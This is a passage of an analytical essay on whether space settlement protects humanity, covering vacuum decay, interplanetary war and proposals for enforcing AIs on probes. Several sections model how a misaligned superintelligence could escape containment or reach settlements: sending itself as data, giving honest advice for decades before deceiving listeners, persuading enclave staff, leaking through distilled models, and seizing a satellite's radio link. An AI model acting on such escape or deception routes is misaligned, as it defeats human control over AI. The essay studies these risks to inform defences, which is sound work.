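"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses ranges that reflect what scientists know and finds a 53 to 99.6 percent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 39 to 85 percent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. These results depend heavily on how uncertain one is about the origin of life, for which there is only one known example. If humanity is alone, the quiet sky is not evidence about whether replicators are dangerous, because nobody else was there to build any.

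The replicators may also exist but not have reached us yet. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, points out that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light has already come halfway when its first light reaches us. If we ignore the expansion of space, a civilisation that started a billion light years away would be visible for a billion years before it arrived. At 90 percent of light speed it would be visible for 111 million years, and at 99 percent for only 10 million. A civilisation could also hide by delaying its visible projects in each galaxy until it had taken the surrounding ones.

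Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson built a model on this idea in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They start from the puzzle that humanity seems early. If intelligent life needs several very unlikely steps, most of it should appear far in the future, on planets of small stars that burn for trillions of years. They suggest that expanding civilisations will have taken most of the universe by then, so latecomers never get the chance to evolve. Since we don't see these civilisations, they must be expanding fast. In the model, they already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe and will meet our descendants in 200 million to 2 billion years. The model's weak point is that the puzzle largely disappears if planets of small stars are poor places for life.

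All three explanations predict an empty-looking sky, so we can't tell from the sky which is right. But its apparent emptiness is evidence against a universe in which replicators are easy to build, civilisations are common and expansion is slow enough to watch. If Hanson and his co-authors are right, distance has only delayed the arrival of another civilisation's machines, and settlements spread across one galaxy could encounter them at about the same time.

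### Where distance becomes absolute

The expansion of space is the one barrier that would stop everything, including vacuum decay. In the standard model of cosmology, this expansion is speeding up. Ord calculates that large distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. Anything more than about 17.3 billion light years away will then recede too fast for even light to cross the gap.

Gravity holds some galaxies together despite this. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, 55 galaxies that will stay together while other groups drift away. The distance to a group now 10 million light years away must double almost 11 times to reach the limit, which takes about 130 billion years. This figure is rough because it ignores the pull between neighbouring groups and uses the eventual doubling time throughout. Ord's estimate is about 150 billion years, and he cites others of 100 and 175 billion.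 He calls the time after this the era of isolation, when a disaster in one group can no longer spread to another.

More distant regions separate much sooner. A signal sent today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away, and a bubble that started there today could never reach us. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (Friedman, Kaiser and Gallicchio, 2013) places the boundary at almost the same distance. About three galaxies cross this boundary every year, out of some 20 billion still within reach.

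This gives fast travellers a chance of escape. Suppose ships leave in all directions, and τ billion years later someone starts a bubble at their starting point. In the simplified cosmology of *Destroying the universe*, the bubble never catches ships that keep moving faster than e^(−τ/17.3) of light speed. The threshold is 94 percent of light speed for a head start of a billion years and 99.4 percent for 100 million years. The ships would have to keep accelerating, because expansion slows anything that coasts. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* pictured the survivors as a thin shell moving outward around a growing region of destruction.

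Ord finds that waiting 10 million years before setting out for other galaxies would put only about 0.2 percent of the reachable ones out of range. That loss would be worth accepting to learn whether vacuum decay is possible before anyone who might cause it moves beyond control.

Civilisation would also have to last until the groups separate. For an even chance of surviving 150 billion years, the total risk from disasters that could destroy everyone could average no more than about one in two billion per century. Isolation also depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. If dark energy weakens enough for the acceleration to stop, the groups might never lose contact.

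Complete separation would also have a drawback, because survivors in one group could never resettle another. Suppose people had settled 100 million groups before contact ended, and each group then had a one in two billion chance per century of dying out for good. A single group would last 200 billion years on average. The last of the 100 million would die out after nearly four trillion years on average, only 19 times as long.

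## Misaligned superintelligence and separate computing sites

Settlements will have to deal with AI long before the expansion of space separates them. Ord groups misaligned AI with vacuum decay as a risk that would strike nearly every planet together. But while vacuum decay would reach the next settlement on its own, a misaligned superintelligence would have to send a copy of itself, persuade someone to help it, or build machines that make the journey. People could try to block each of these.

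### Hassabis and Musk

The best-known warning that AI could follow people into space comes from a private conversation between Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. They met at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory. According to *The Control Key*, a Time article carried by Magzter, Musk said during the visit that people on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because superintelligent machines might decide to dispose of us.

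In that version, AI is one more reason to leave Earth. In the New York Times version, which Gizmodo quotes, Hassabis replied that the plan would fail if superintelligent machines also went to Mars and wiped out the people there, which is a reason to doubt that leaving would help. Musk was reportedly speechless. Soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind, as did Peter Thiel. According to Business Insider, Musk invested because he wanted to learn more about the technology. Both versions are recollections, and neither explains how the machines would get to Mars.

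### How an AI could reach another settlement

A misaligned superintelligence could travel between settlements fastest as data, because an AI model is a file that a laser or radio link can carry. In 2024 NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent test data by laser at 25 million bits per second from 226 million kilometres away, about the average distance between Earth and Mars. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does, would take up about eight trillion bits at one byte each. At Psyche's rate, it would reach Mars in under four days, compared with seven months for a spacecraft. Nobody knows how large a superintelligence would be, but one a hundred times larger than this would take about a year to send.

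The same equipment would be almost useless between stars. The received signal weakens with the square of the distance, so sending the trillion-parameter file from the nearest star would take about 300 million years. A bigger transmitter or receiver could greatly shorten that time, but the settlement would still need computers able to run the AI, so people are unlikely to download one from another star by accident.

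Persuasion takes much less data. By the same simple scaling, ten pages of plain text would take about ten years to get through from the nearest star, even with Psyche's equipment. Ten pages could contain the design of a useful machine with a hidden purpose, or a convincing warning about a neighbour. The AI might also send honest and valuable advice for fifty years before it deceived anyone.

Probes are slower and may give some warning, but they need no cooperation from anyone at the destination.

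### Settlements that stop listening

Rendall accepts that vacuum decay would reach every settlement, but in *Space settlement and the time of perils* he disputes that misaligned AI would, because a transmission needs recipients as well as a sender. He thinks many settlements would stay in contact with others, but probably not all. Some would cut contact partly out of fear of the disasters that Ord describes.

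Rendall expects some messages to get past the settlements' bans. Totalitarian governments in the last century never fully stopped their citizens from hearing foreign broadcasts, and a misaligned superintelligence might be very good at tricking people into listening. Some settlements would therefore use their own superintelligence to keep messages out, and Rendall thinks those that succeeded might survive indefinitely.

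A small calculation shows why a ban might need such a guard. Suppose a settlement has 1,000 people, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of secretly breaking the ban. The chance that nobody breaks it for a century is about 0.005 percent. A breach need not be fatal, because hearing a broadcast falls far short of running an AI, and large receivers and powerful computers are harder to hide than a radio.

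Rendall's argument also depends on whether the isolated settlements succeed or fail independently. Suppose four of his ten settlements cut contact, and each has a 30 percent chance of keeping the AI out. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 76 percent. If any trick that works on one works on all, the probability is 30 percent. Since the same superintelligence would be choosing what to send to all four, the lower figure may be closer to the truth.

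Rendall also counts settlements without modern technology among the possible survivors, but a commenter on his post pointed out that people probably can't live on another planet without technology at least as good as today's. A community in the solar system that gave up modern technology would then have to be on Earth, where the distance between planets wouldn't protect it.

### Why an AI might attack settlements that ignore it

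An attacker could still send a probe to a settlement that refuses all messages. Rendall replied that an attacker would need "a strange set of motives" to go after hermits elsewhere in the solar system. He also expects defenders who can see an attack coming to have the advantage, unless their settlement has returned to pre-modern conditions.

One commenter thought that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably do the same on every planet in the solar system. Other planets are far less habitable than Earth, so their settlements would be easier to destroy. On Earth, people who lose their homes and power can still breathe. Another commenter was more hopeful, because killing many people spread over many places is harder than killing a few in one place. That argument is good for most disasters but weaker for machines that copy themselves, since they can multiply to match the number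 of targets.

The same sceptic made a better argument about motive, using the example of the Sentinelese, islanders in the Indian Ocean who refuse contact with outsiders. If a misaligned AI has no reason to kill them, some people will survive on Earth anyway, so settlements in space add little protection. But an AI that kills them to turn all available resources into computing power has the same reason to take a colony on Pluto.

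Distance could still help in cases between these two, such as if an AI wanted only what is on Earth, or if something stopped it before it got any farther. But an AI that wanted energy would have a strong reason to expand, because Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. If it took Mercury apart to build solar collectors, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, people living there would die even if the AI had no hostility toward them, and people farther out could lose their sunlight.

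A settlement that protects itself with its own superintelligence would be harder to deceive, but it would also become a possible rival to other AIs, which would give them more reason to attack it. Even an AI that didn't care about a few thousand miners might be very concerned about a rival superintelligence.

Lukas Finnveden, who expects defence to have the advantage in space, is more confident that settlements could survive. He disagreed with Stone's estimate of an 80 percent chance that artificial superintelligence would end a galactic civilisation. He also expects travel between stars to be so slow and difficult that people will have very capable AI, and plenty of time to plan with its help, before they settle other systems. This depends on people having solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

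On these assumptions, settlers would arrive with an aligned AI and could prepare before any attacker reached them, so they might well hold out. The argument is much weaker for a young colony on Mars, which would be close to Earth and far weaker than whoever controlled Earth. It also fails if the first superintelligence is misaligned, because the settlers would probably never leave. An aligned AI guarding a settlement would also need as much material and energy as an attacker. If it never left its own habitat, it would eventually face an opponent that had taken everything else in the system.

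### What a compute enclave has to keep out

People can already isolate computers on Earth. An isolated computing site might be meant to contain a dangerous AI or to protect a good one from outside interference, but its barrier has to stop much the same things in both cases.

The most obvious is data, whether it travels by cable, by radio or on a disk. Blocking all of it would make an enclave useless to its owner, who presumably wants answers from the AI. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a University of Virginia institute, describes a compromise for military and intelligence work. The AI would be trained in a physically separate facility, which would send out only its results or "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. But a model distilled from a misaligned one might also imitate its bad behaviour, and so carry that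 behaviour out of the enclave.

People are another channel, because someone has to read the results, repair the machines and decide who may enter, and an AI could try to persuade any of them. At Biosphere 2, two former crew members broke the seal because they thought it was right.

Hardware wears out, so enclaves need new chips, and every delivery is a contact with the outside world. A flaw in a chip's design would reach every enclave that bought the chip.

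Shared software is the hardest to block because it may already be inside an enclave when the enclave is sealed. Two enclaves that start with copies of the same model have the same faults. Operators can also be wrong about whether an enclave is closed. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported four incidents in which supposedly isolated test environments were connected to the internet.

Even when isolation works, it puts an enclave at a disadvantage. The enclave can't sell services over a network, buy computing time elsewhere or receive improvements as soon as others make them. If AI outside doubles in some useful ability every year, an enclave that accepts no updates for five years falls behind by a factor of 32. Its owner is then like the cautious settlements in the site model, which have fewer accidents but start new settlements more slowly.

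Operators could reduce this drawback by waiting to install updates until other people had used them without trouble. Like American Samoa's five-day quarantine, such a delay catches only problems that show up before it ends. It also works only if others are willing to install the updates first.

### The server that saved Maersk's network

In 2017, the malware NotPetya entered the shipping company Maersk through a compromised update to a program called MeDoc, according to *Maersk NotPetya* (2026). Maersk had not divided its network into separate parts, and the malware destroyed 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) puts the worldwide damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. It adds that the systems on Maersk's ships still worked but were of little use, because staff could not take on new cargo or open the gates at the ports.

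Maersk's staff found backups, three to seven days old, for almost every server except the domain controllers, which hold a map of the network and determine who may use each system. TimeMachineGo's *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018), quoting Wired, explains that these had no backup because the company's 150 or so controllers constantly copied data to one another, so any of them could replace the rest. NotPetya wiped all but one of them at the same time. After calling hundreds of administrators around the world, the staff found the intact one in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the attack (Bekker, 2018).

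Maersk could rebuild from that copy. The company reinstalled its servers and computers in ten days and put the cost of the attack at $250 million to $300 million, according to BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory*. The article cautions that the Ghana story comes from journalists, not an official investigation. Maersk's own head of security says in Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* that the surviving copy was in Lagos, Nigeria, and recalls booking it a first-class seat on the next flight out. The accounts agree that a power cut saved the copy.

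If the 150 controllers had failed independently, the chance of losing them all would have been negligible. In practice they amounted to a single backup, even though they were in many different countries. One survived by luck, because it happened to be offline. If each controller was offline at random for half a percent of the time, or about two days a year, there was a 53 percent chance that at least one would be offline at any given moment. Maersk could have raised that to 100 percent by always keeping one unplugged.

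NotPetya also shows why updates are a difficult problem for enclaves. The malware arrived in an update, but *Maersk NotPetya* lists missing updates among the weaknesses that the attack exposed. An enclave that refused every update would avoid malware delivered that way, but its software would accumulate known flaws that an attacker could use if anyone reconnected it.

The comparison with a superintelligence is limited. NotPetya didn't search for a missing server, but a capable AI might, or it might stay hidden until every backup contained a copy of it. Maersk also had working telephones, airlines and computer suppliers to help it rebuild from the data on the server in Ghana. The last enclave left after a global catastrophe would have to do the rebuilding itself.

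### Whether different models would fail independently

Maersk's controllers were all alike, so running a different company's AI in each enclave might work better. Tests of language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, give some evidence on whether it would.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and more possible answers to each question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

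Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but models from different companies could also share many. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Since every enclave's owner would want an accurate model, the enclaves' models would probably share many errors too.

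Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, a situation close to the one the backup formula describes. Each firm used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.75^20, or 0.3 percent, would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so this figure doesn't measure error alone. Even so, the 20 firms' decisions were far from independent, although the firms used different models.

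For two enclaves, the effect of correlation is easy to calculate. Suppose each has a probability p of failing, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general form of this equation for pairs of models that judge the same claims. They tested 15 models, mainly by reading the models' internal activity. With one method of reading it, they found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. The table applies those two values to enclaves only as an illustration.

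| Chance that each enclave fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, different families (ρ = 0.26) | Both fail, same family (ρ = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.27% | 0.37% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.026% | 0.036% |

Using a different model family removes a fifth to a third of the joint risk in each row. Full independence would remove far more, especially when failures are rare. If each enclave has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, two enclaves with models from different families are about 260 times as likely to fail together as two independent ones. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, mixing families barely changed how often both models accepted the same false claim. The rate fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one way of reading the models and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another, because pairs differed much more in the accuracy of their individual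 models.

Adding more models also has a limited effect. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models, used as judges, provides only about as much information as two independent judges. If disasters were similarly correlated across enclaves, nine enclaves would protect humanity about as well as two independent ones.

But humanity doesn't need a majority of models to be right to survive, which makes the evidence somewhat more encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. If each question were a danger and one correct answer were enough for humanity to survive, the 15 models would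 fail on 1.6 percent of them, compared with 9.5 percent for the best model. That is a sixfold improvement, but the models are still far from independent. Fifteen independent models that were each wrong half the time would all be wrong on only 0.003 percent of questions.

Exam results are an imperfect guide to disasters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all failed the same 6 of 46 questions, but it raises the possibility that some shared errors come from faulty questions. Exams also give every model the same questions, while enclaves would face different problems at different times, so two enclaves with the same weakness might not both encounter the situation that exposes it in the same century. A hostile superintelligence would remove that advantage, because it could try the same trick on all of them. None of these tests measured whether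 models from different companies would develop the same bad goals, which matters more for misalignment than whether they make the same mistakes about law.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies now plan to run AI on satellites, mainly because solar panels produce more energy in space. NSDPI lists physical separation as one of the benefits. So far, very little of this hardware is in orbit. NewSpace Index's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026) shows that by the end of July 2026 companies had planned about 1.26 million data-centre satellites and launched 13, of which 12 belonged to a Chinese project. In October Google launched a prototype with four of its AI chips (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). It received its first AI response from orbit later that month. S&P Global reports that an orbital data centre run by Kepler Communications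 has 44 graphics processors.

Much larger systems may follow. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, which the company calls Starmind. According to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026), the licence requires the first by November 2033 and all by 2040. Musk guessed that launches could begin in the third quarter of 2027, while Amazon and others argued that completing the project could take centuries. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) predicts that no meaningful share of computing will be in orbit before 2030, but considers it credible that much of the capacity added in the 2030s will be. That forecast assumes AI doesn't transform the economy first.

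Starmind would be physically separate from Earth but connected to its networks. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes laser links that connect the satellites to one another and to SpaceX's Starlink network, which passes the traffic to ground stations. The satellites would orbit 500 to 2,000 kilometres above Earth, so a signal sent straight down would arrive in less than seven thousandths of a second. They would process data for people on Earth. An AI that could spread between data centres on the ground could spread to the satellites just as easily.

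The satellites would also share suppliers. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced a computing platform for Starmind that other AI spacecraft may also use (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Google's prototype launched on a SpaceX rocket. Google has since booked a launch with SpaceX's competitor Blue Origin (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). But Forethought considers SpaceX's Starship the only rocket on course to launch data centres cheaply in large numbers.

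The satellites also could not last long without Earth. Nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit, and Forethought assumes in its cost model that satellites lose about 9 percent of their computing capacity each year. At that rate, half would be gone about seven years after the launches stopped and nine-tenths after 24 years. By comparison, the people of Henderson may have lasted more than a century after their supplies ended.

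Orbit does protect computers from floods, fires and armies on the ground. NSDPI points out that no single strike could destroy a large group of satellites, and Forethought adds that data in orbit may be harder to steal. A company that wanted a real enclave could build a satellite with no laser links and only a narrow radio channel. No visitor could bring in a disk, but technicians also couldn't go in to switch the satellite off. If the AI on board took control of the radio channel, people on Earth would have to shoot the satellite down or wait for its chips to fail.

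## Political arguments about war and enforcement between settlements

Settlements might also destroy each other on purpose. Nobody has fought a war between planets, so writers on the subject reason from wars between states on Earth. History can show that frightened governments sometimes arm against each other although neither wants to fight, but not how often that would happen in space, where the conditions are so different. No theory of relations between states is based on neighbours whose distance from each other changes as much as that between planets. Al Globus, an advocate of settlement, points out in *Not so dark skies* (The Space Review) that France and Germany always share a border, whereas the distance between Earth and Mars varies from 55 million to 401 million kilometres.

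### Deudney on weapons and restraint

The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes the fullest case against space settlement in his 2020 book *Dark Skies*. He thinks people should stay on Earth for at least a few centuries. He also thinks spaceflight has already made nuclear war more likely, because long-range missiles travel through space.

He expects space settlement to add six dangers. Worlds would go to war with each other, and someone might steer an asteroid into Earth. Governments would abandon agreements that restrain dangerous technology. Threats from nearby space would push Earth towards a totalitarian world government. People elsewhere would evolve into new species that cared little for humans. More groups doing research in more places would also cause disasters that nobody has foreseen.

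Asteroids are central to the book because a system that can push one away from Earth could also push one towards it. Globus replies that making an asteroid miss Earth is far easier than making it hit. Delaying it by a few minutes is enough to make it miss, but aiming it takes accurate predictions over years or decades. A suitable asteroid might not pass a given target for centuries, and the people who track asteroids for safety would probably notice a diverted one in time. He concedes that a large mining industry would eventually learn to aim asteroids and that a spy among the trackers could hide one. But he considers nuclear weapons better in almost every way, since they are smaller, more accurate and easier to hide.

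This only slightly weakens Deudney's claims about war, treaties and tyranny, although Globus thinks it undermines them. Those claims rely on a threat to Earth from nearby space, and settlements could threaten Earth with nuclear weapons if those are the better choice. Even a small war could harm bystanders. Perkovich (2022), in a review of the book, warns that debris from conflicts or accidents can cause further collisions. Habitats in similar orbits around Earth would all be exposed to this debris, so a fight between two of them could wreck the rest.

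Deudney's more troubling argument is that settlements would make dangerous technologies harder to restrain. Treaties limit nuclear weapons, and governments might want similar ones for biotechnology, nanotechnology and superintelligence. Tension between Earth and its settlements could weaken existing treaties and prevent new ones. There would also be more governments to persuade. If each settlement independently has a 95 percent chance of joining a ban, the chance that all of them join is 60 percent for ten settlements and 0.6 percent for a hundred. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, he applies this argument to AI because nobody on Earth could stop a distant colony from building a hostile AI.

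The danger from a settlement that refuses to join a ban depends on whether the banned technology can spread beyond it. Refusing a ban on breeding deadly viruses may endanger only the settlement itself if ships rarely leave it, but refusing a ban on self-replicating probes endangers everybody. A laser link could carry a large AI model to Mars in days, which weakens Globus's hope that the vacuum between settlements would be a barrier even to superintelligence.

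Globus accepts the point about unforeseen disasters but argues that destroying every settlement would take a bigger disaster than destroying Earth would. Ord weighs the same two considerations in his model, the protection from backups and the danger from extra actors, but neither Deudney nor Globus estimates the size of either.

Deudney's own plan to keep everyone on Earth for centuries would require a government able to stop any launch of settlers, and according to the summary, he says too little about the coercion involved. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who counts himself among Deudney's adversaries, found little support in *Dark Skies* for the prediction that Deudney's policies would turn out better, according to his 2023 review of the book. Globus complains that Deudney never compares the dangers of settlement with those of staying on one planet that has thousands of nuclear warheads.

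### Torres on fear between species

Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, drew on Deudney's book before it came out and applied its argument to settlement beyond the solar system. *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) is Torres's own summary of a longer journal article. Torres begins by arguing that people on different planets would adapt to different conditions and alter their bodies and brains much faster than natural selection could. Eventually they would become separate species with their own languages, religions and emotions. Some species might doubt that others were conscious, and so feel no duty to spare them pain.

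Such neighbours would find it hard to trust each other. One builds defences, another suspects it of planning an attack and arms itself, and the first takes this as proof of hostility. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

Within a country, people escape the dilemma by accepting a common ruler, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford's response to Deudney, opens with Kant's hope that states would unite under common laws until the union included all peoples. Such a union might work in the solar system, where messages take minutes or hours, but Torres thinks it can't work between stars. A call for help from a planet 20 light years away takes 20 years to arrive, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light needs another 80 years to get there.

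Torres also doubts that settlements could deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, because a victim with billions of neighbours might not know which of them to punish. For example, suppose a settlement believes there is a 10 percent chance that its neighbour will one day attack. Any first strike destroys its target with probability s, and a failed one brings fatal retaliation with probability r but otherwise ends the conflict. The settlement's risk of being destroyed is then 0.1s if it waits and (1 − s)r if it strikes first. If survivors always identify their attacker (r = 1), striking first is safer only when s is above 91 percent. If they identify it one time in ten (r = 0.1), striking first is safer whenever s is above 50 percent.

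Fear alone would seldom justify attacking a neighbour that was well defended and could identify its attacker. Torres expects that settlements will be neither well defended nor able to identify their attackers, since defences have often lagged behind new weapons. If the solar system had only ten settlements, though, a victim would have nine suspects, and telescopes might well show which one was responsible.

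In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher argues that if peace requires a common ruler and none is possible, as Torres claims, it follows only that a catastrophic war cannot be ruled out, not that it is likely. Torres rejected democracy and profitable trade as substitutes for a ruler because nothing guarantees that colonies would have either. Danaher replies that people who took every barely plausible danger this seriously would have to give up many ordinary activities. He also thinks that colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate would have less to fight about than people crowded together on Earth.

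### Ćirković and Rendall on means and motive

Milan Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* disputes Torres's picture of future minds. He argues that aggression and territorial defence are products of natural selection, and that beings who design their own successors would leave these traits out. But the security dilemma could remain without them, because it requires only fear, which is reasonable in any mind whose neighbour could kill it.

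Ćirković argues more convincingly that a war would gain little. Defenders who were losing could destroy whatever the attackers had come for. Even if people had settled 99 percent of the galaxy's stars, billions of stars would remain undefended, so attackers would have little reason to take an occupied one. A movement that wanted to spread its faith would need far fewer resources to do so by radio than by fleet.

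He is too quick to dismiss weapons that could destroy a galaxy. He calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take the energy in more than 3,000 suns' worth of matter and at least ten million years. But an attacker could kill the people who live around those stars without pulling the stars apart. Self-replicating probes could do this with a tiny fraction of that energy.

Ćirković objects on moral grounds that Torres's argument would also require a ruler to suppress diversity on Earth. If diversity leads to war, it should do so sooner there, where enemies can easily reach each other. He points out that the worst atrocities in history, such as the Holocaust and the purges under Stalin and Mao, came from attempts to impose uniformity. That history is a serious warning about any attempt to prevent war by making settlements alike.

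Rendall argues in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that distance makes war between settlements less likely. He notes that Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight, presumably because they have almost nothing to do with each other. Deudney had compared the solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs", at least until weapons become fast enough to make up for the greater distances. Rendall answers that a bomb big enough to obliterate an island is no threat if nobody can deliver it. He adds that among scholars who find it useful to ask whether attack or defence has the advantage, most think defence usually does, though they disagree about whether the balance can be identified.

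He also cites the Atlantic, which once made war between Europe and the Americas impractical. But the ocean protected the Americas only until Europeans had ships that could cross it. Conquest and disease then killed most of the people there. A settlement whose neighbours developed much faster could suffer the same fate. Distance doesn't always remove the motive for war either. In 1982 Britain sent a fleet about 13,000 kilometres to retake the Falkland Islands, which had little economic value.

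The historical cases therefore support Rendall when settlements are about equally advanced and want little from each other, but support Deudney and Torres when one settlement is far ahead.

### Harms that need no invasion

*A nightwatchman on every probe*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, assumes that defence is easy and no settlement can conquer another. Even if that kept the peace, a single settlement could still ruin the future for the rest.

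A settlement could waste resources it shares with others by burning those of whole stars in a race for territory, as the "locusts" Carlsmith describes would. Forethought is unsure how large the waste would be, since nobody knows how quickly a civilisation could harvest most of a star's energy.

A settlement could also kill everyone, for example by triggering vacuum decay, and nobody would be left to punish it.

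A settlement could also create suffering on a scale far beyond factory farming, perhaps in vast numbers of simulated minds. Strong defences would make this worse, because they would protect the torturers from anyone who wants to stop them. Ćirković objects that pessimists count only the terrible simulations and ignore the happy ones. That may be a fair complaint about how they weigh total happiness against total suffering, but the happy simulations don't help the victims. Confining the catastrophe to one settlement doesn't help them either, since they are trapped inside it.

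Forethought argues that failures like these become inevitable across billions of galaxies whose cultures slowly diverge. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, it makes an exception for the destruction of everyone, which may be physically impossible.

### An enforcing AI on every probe

Punishment from a distant capital would come too late. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A signal to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long. Ćirković is more optimistic. He considers delays of years or decades comparable to those in ancient empires, particularly if people live much longer, but he gives no example of an empire with delays that long.

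Forethought therefore proposes requiring every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI, which would enforce a short list of rules in the settlement the probe founds. The AI would keep enough power that nobody in the settlement could overcome it. The proposal is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and their property and enforces contracts.

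The superintelligence would monitor large-scale industry, the use of computers and any attempt to build another superintelligence. It would stop people from creating astronomical suffering, seizing resources that belong to others or making weapons that could destroy everyone. It would also stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the superintelligence on board. The settlement would govern itself in other matters.

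People could also ask the enforcers to police bargains. Suppose a settlement in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda each promise to use some of their resources for something the other values. If one cheats, the other could keep its side of the bargain for over two million years before finding out. An enforcer stationed at each settlement could prevent the cheating.

The idea comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. A supplement on space governance briefly suggests having probes carry such an AI to stop colonies from taking space that others own. Forethought would also have the AI protect everyone from destruction and prevent extreme suffering. Forethought credits earlier versions of the idea, including a forum comment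 by Avi Parrack, and says it resembles a proposal by Nick Bostrom for monitoring individuals on Earth.

Because the original purpose of enforcement was to protect property, it matters who owns what. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that the scenario lets people sell their claims to galaxies, so those who were rich before superintelligence could end up owning much of space forever. An enforcer that protected those claims would make the division very hard to undo.

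Forethought admits that its proposal could lock in bad rules. A code that is too broad or too hard to change might stop moral progress, but one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous people get around it. Updates would help, but they travel no faster than light. If someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe, a settlement 10,000 light years away won't hear of it for 10,000 years, and might make the same discovery in the meantime. Forethought expects scientists to identify nearly all such dangers before the first probes leave. The scientists could take a long time to do this, since Ord finds that even a very long delay would put few galaxies out of reach.

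The surveillance would have to be extensive, possibly covering every large factory in every system. Forethought says that nobody should trust a present-day government with such power, and that it would probably oppose its own proposal without a strong guarantee that the AI would enforce only the narrow code. The enforcers could limit these drawbacks by switching themselves off once the expansion of space has cut groups of galaxies off from each other, but that would leave future victims of cruelty without protection.

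Forethought wants the expected number of enforcement failures, across all settlements and the whole future, to be far below one. In one galaxy with 100 billion settled systems, over the roughly 150 billion years until contact ends, each enforcer could fail no more than once in 150 billion billion centuries. No test could confirm a rate that low. Forethought hopes for mathematical proofs that the software is correct, but a proof would show only that the software follows its specification, and people would still have to write a specification that forbids the right things.

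The remaining drawback is that a flaw in the enforcer would be present in every settlement. Using different designs would help, but each added design might miss a weapon. Ord's formula for settlements applies here if designs take the place of settlements. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of turning on the people it guards and a 0.01 percent chance of missing a weapon that kills everyone. If every settlement uses the same design, the risk of losing everybody is about 1 percent. With two independent designs it falls to 0.03 percent, provided that a rogue enforcer attacks only its own settlement. With ten designs it rises again to 0.1 percent. A few designs would be best, but independence seems hard to achieve even between rival companies, judging by today's language models.

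A commenter on *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposed a trial within the solar system first. People would receive ten times their present resources, see what went wrong, and then receive ten times more. After about seven further steps, each person would have a full share of the Sun's output. The trial would reveal many failures while help was still nearby, but it couldn't show how settlers behave when they know nobody can reach them for decades.

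### Limits on power, divergence and number

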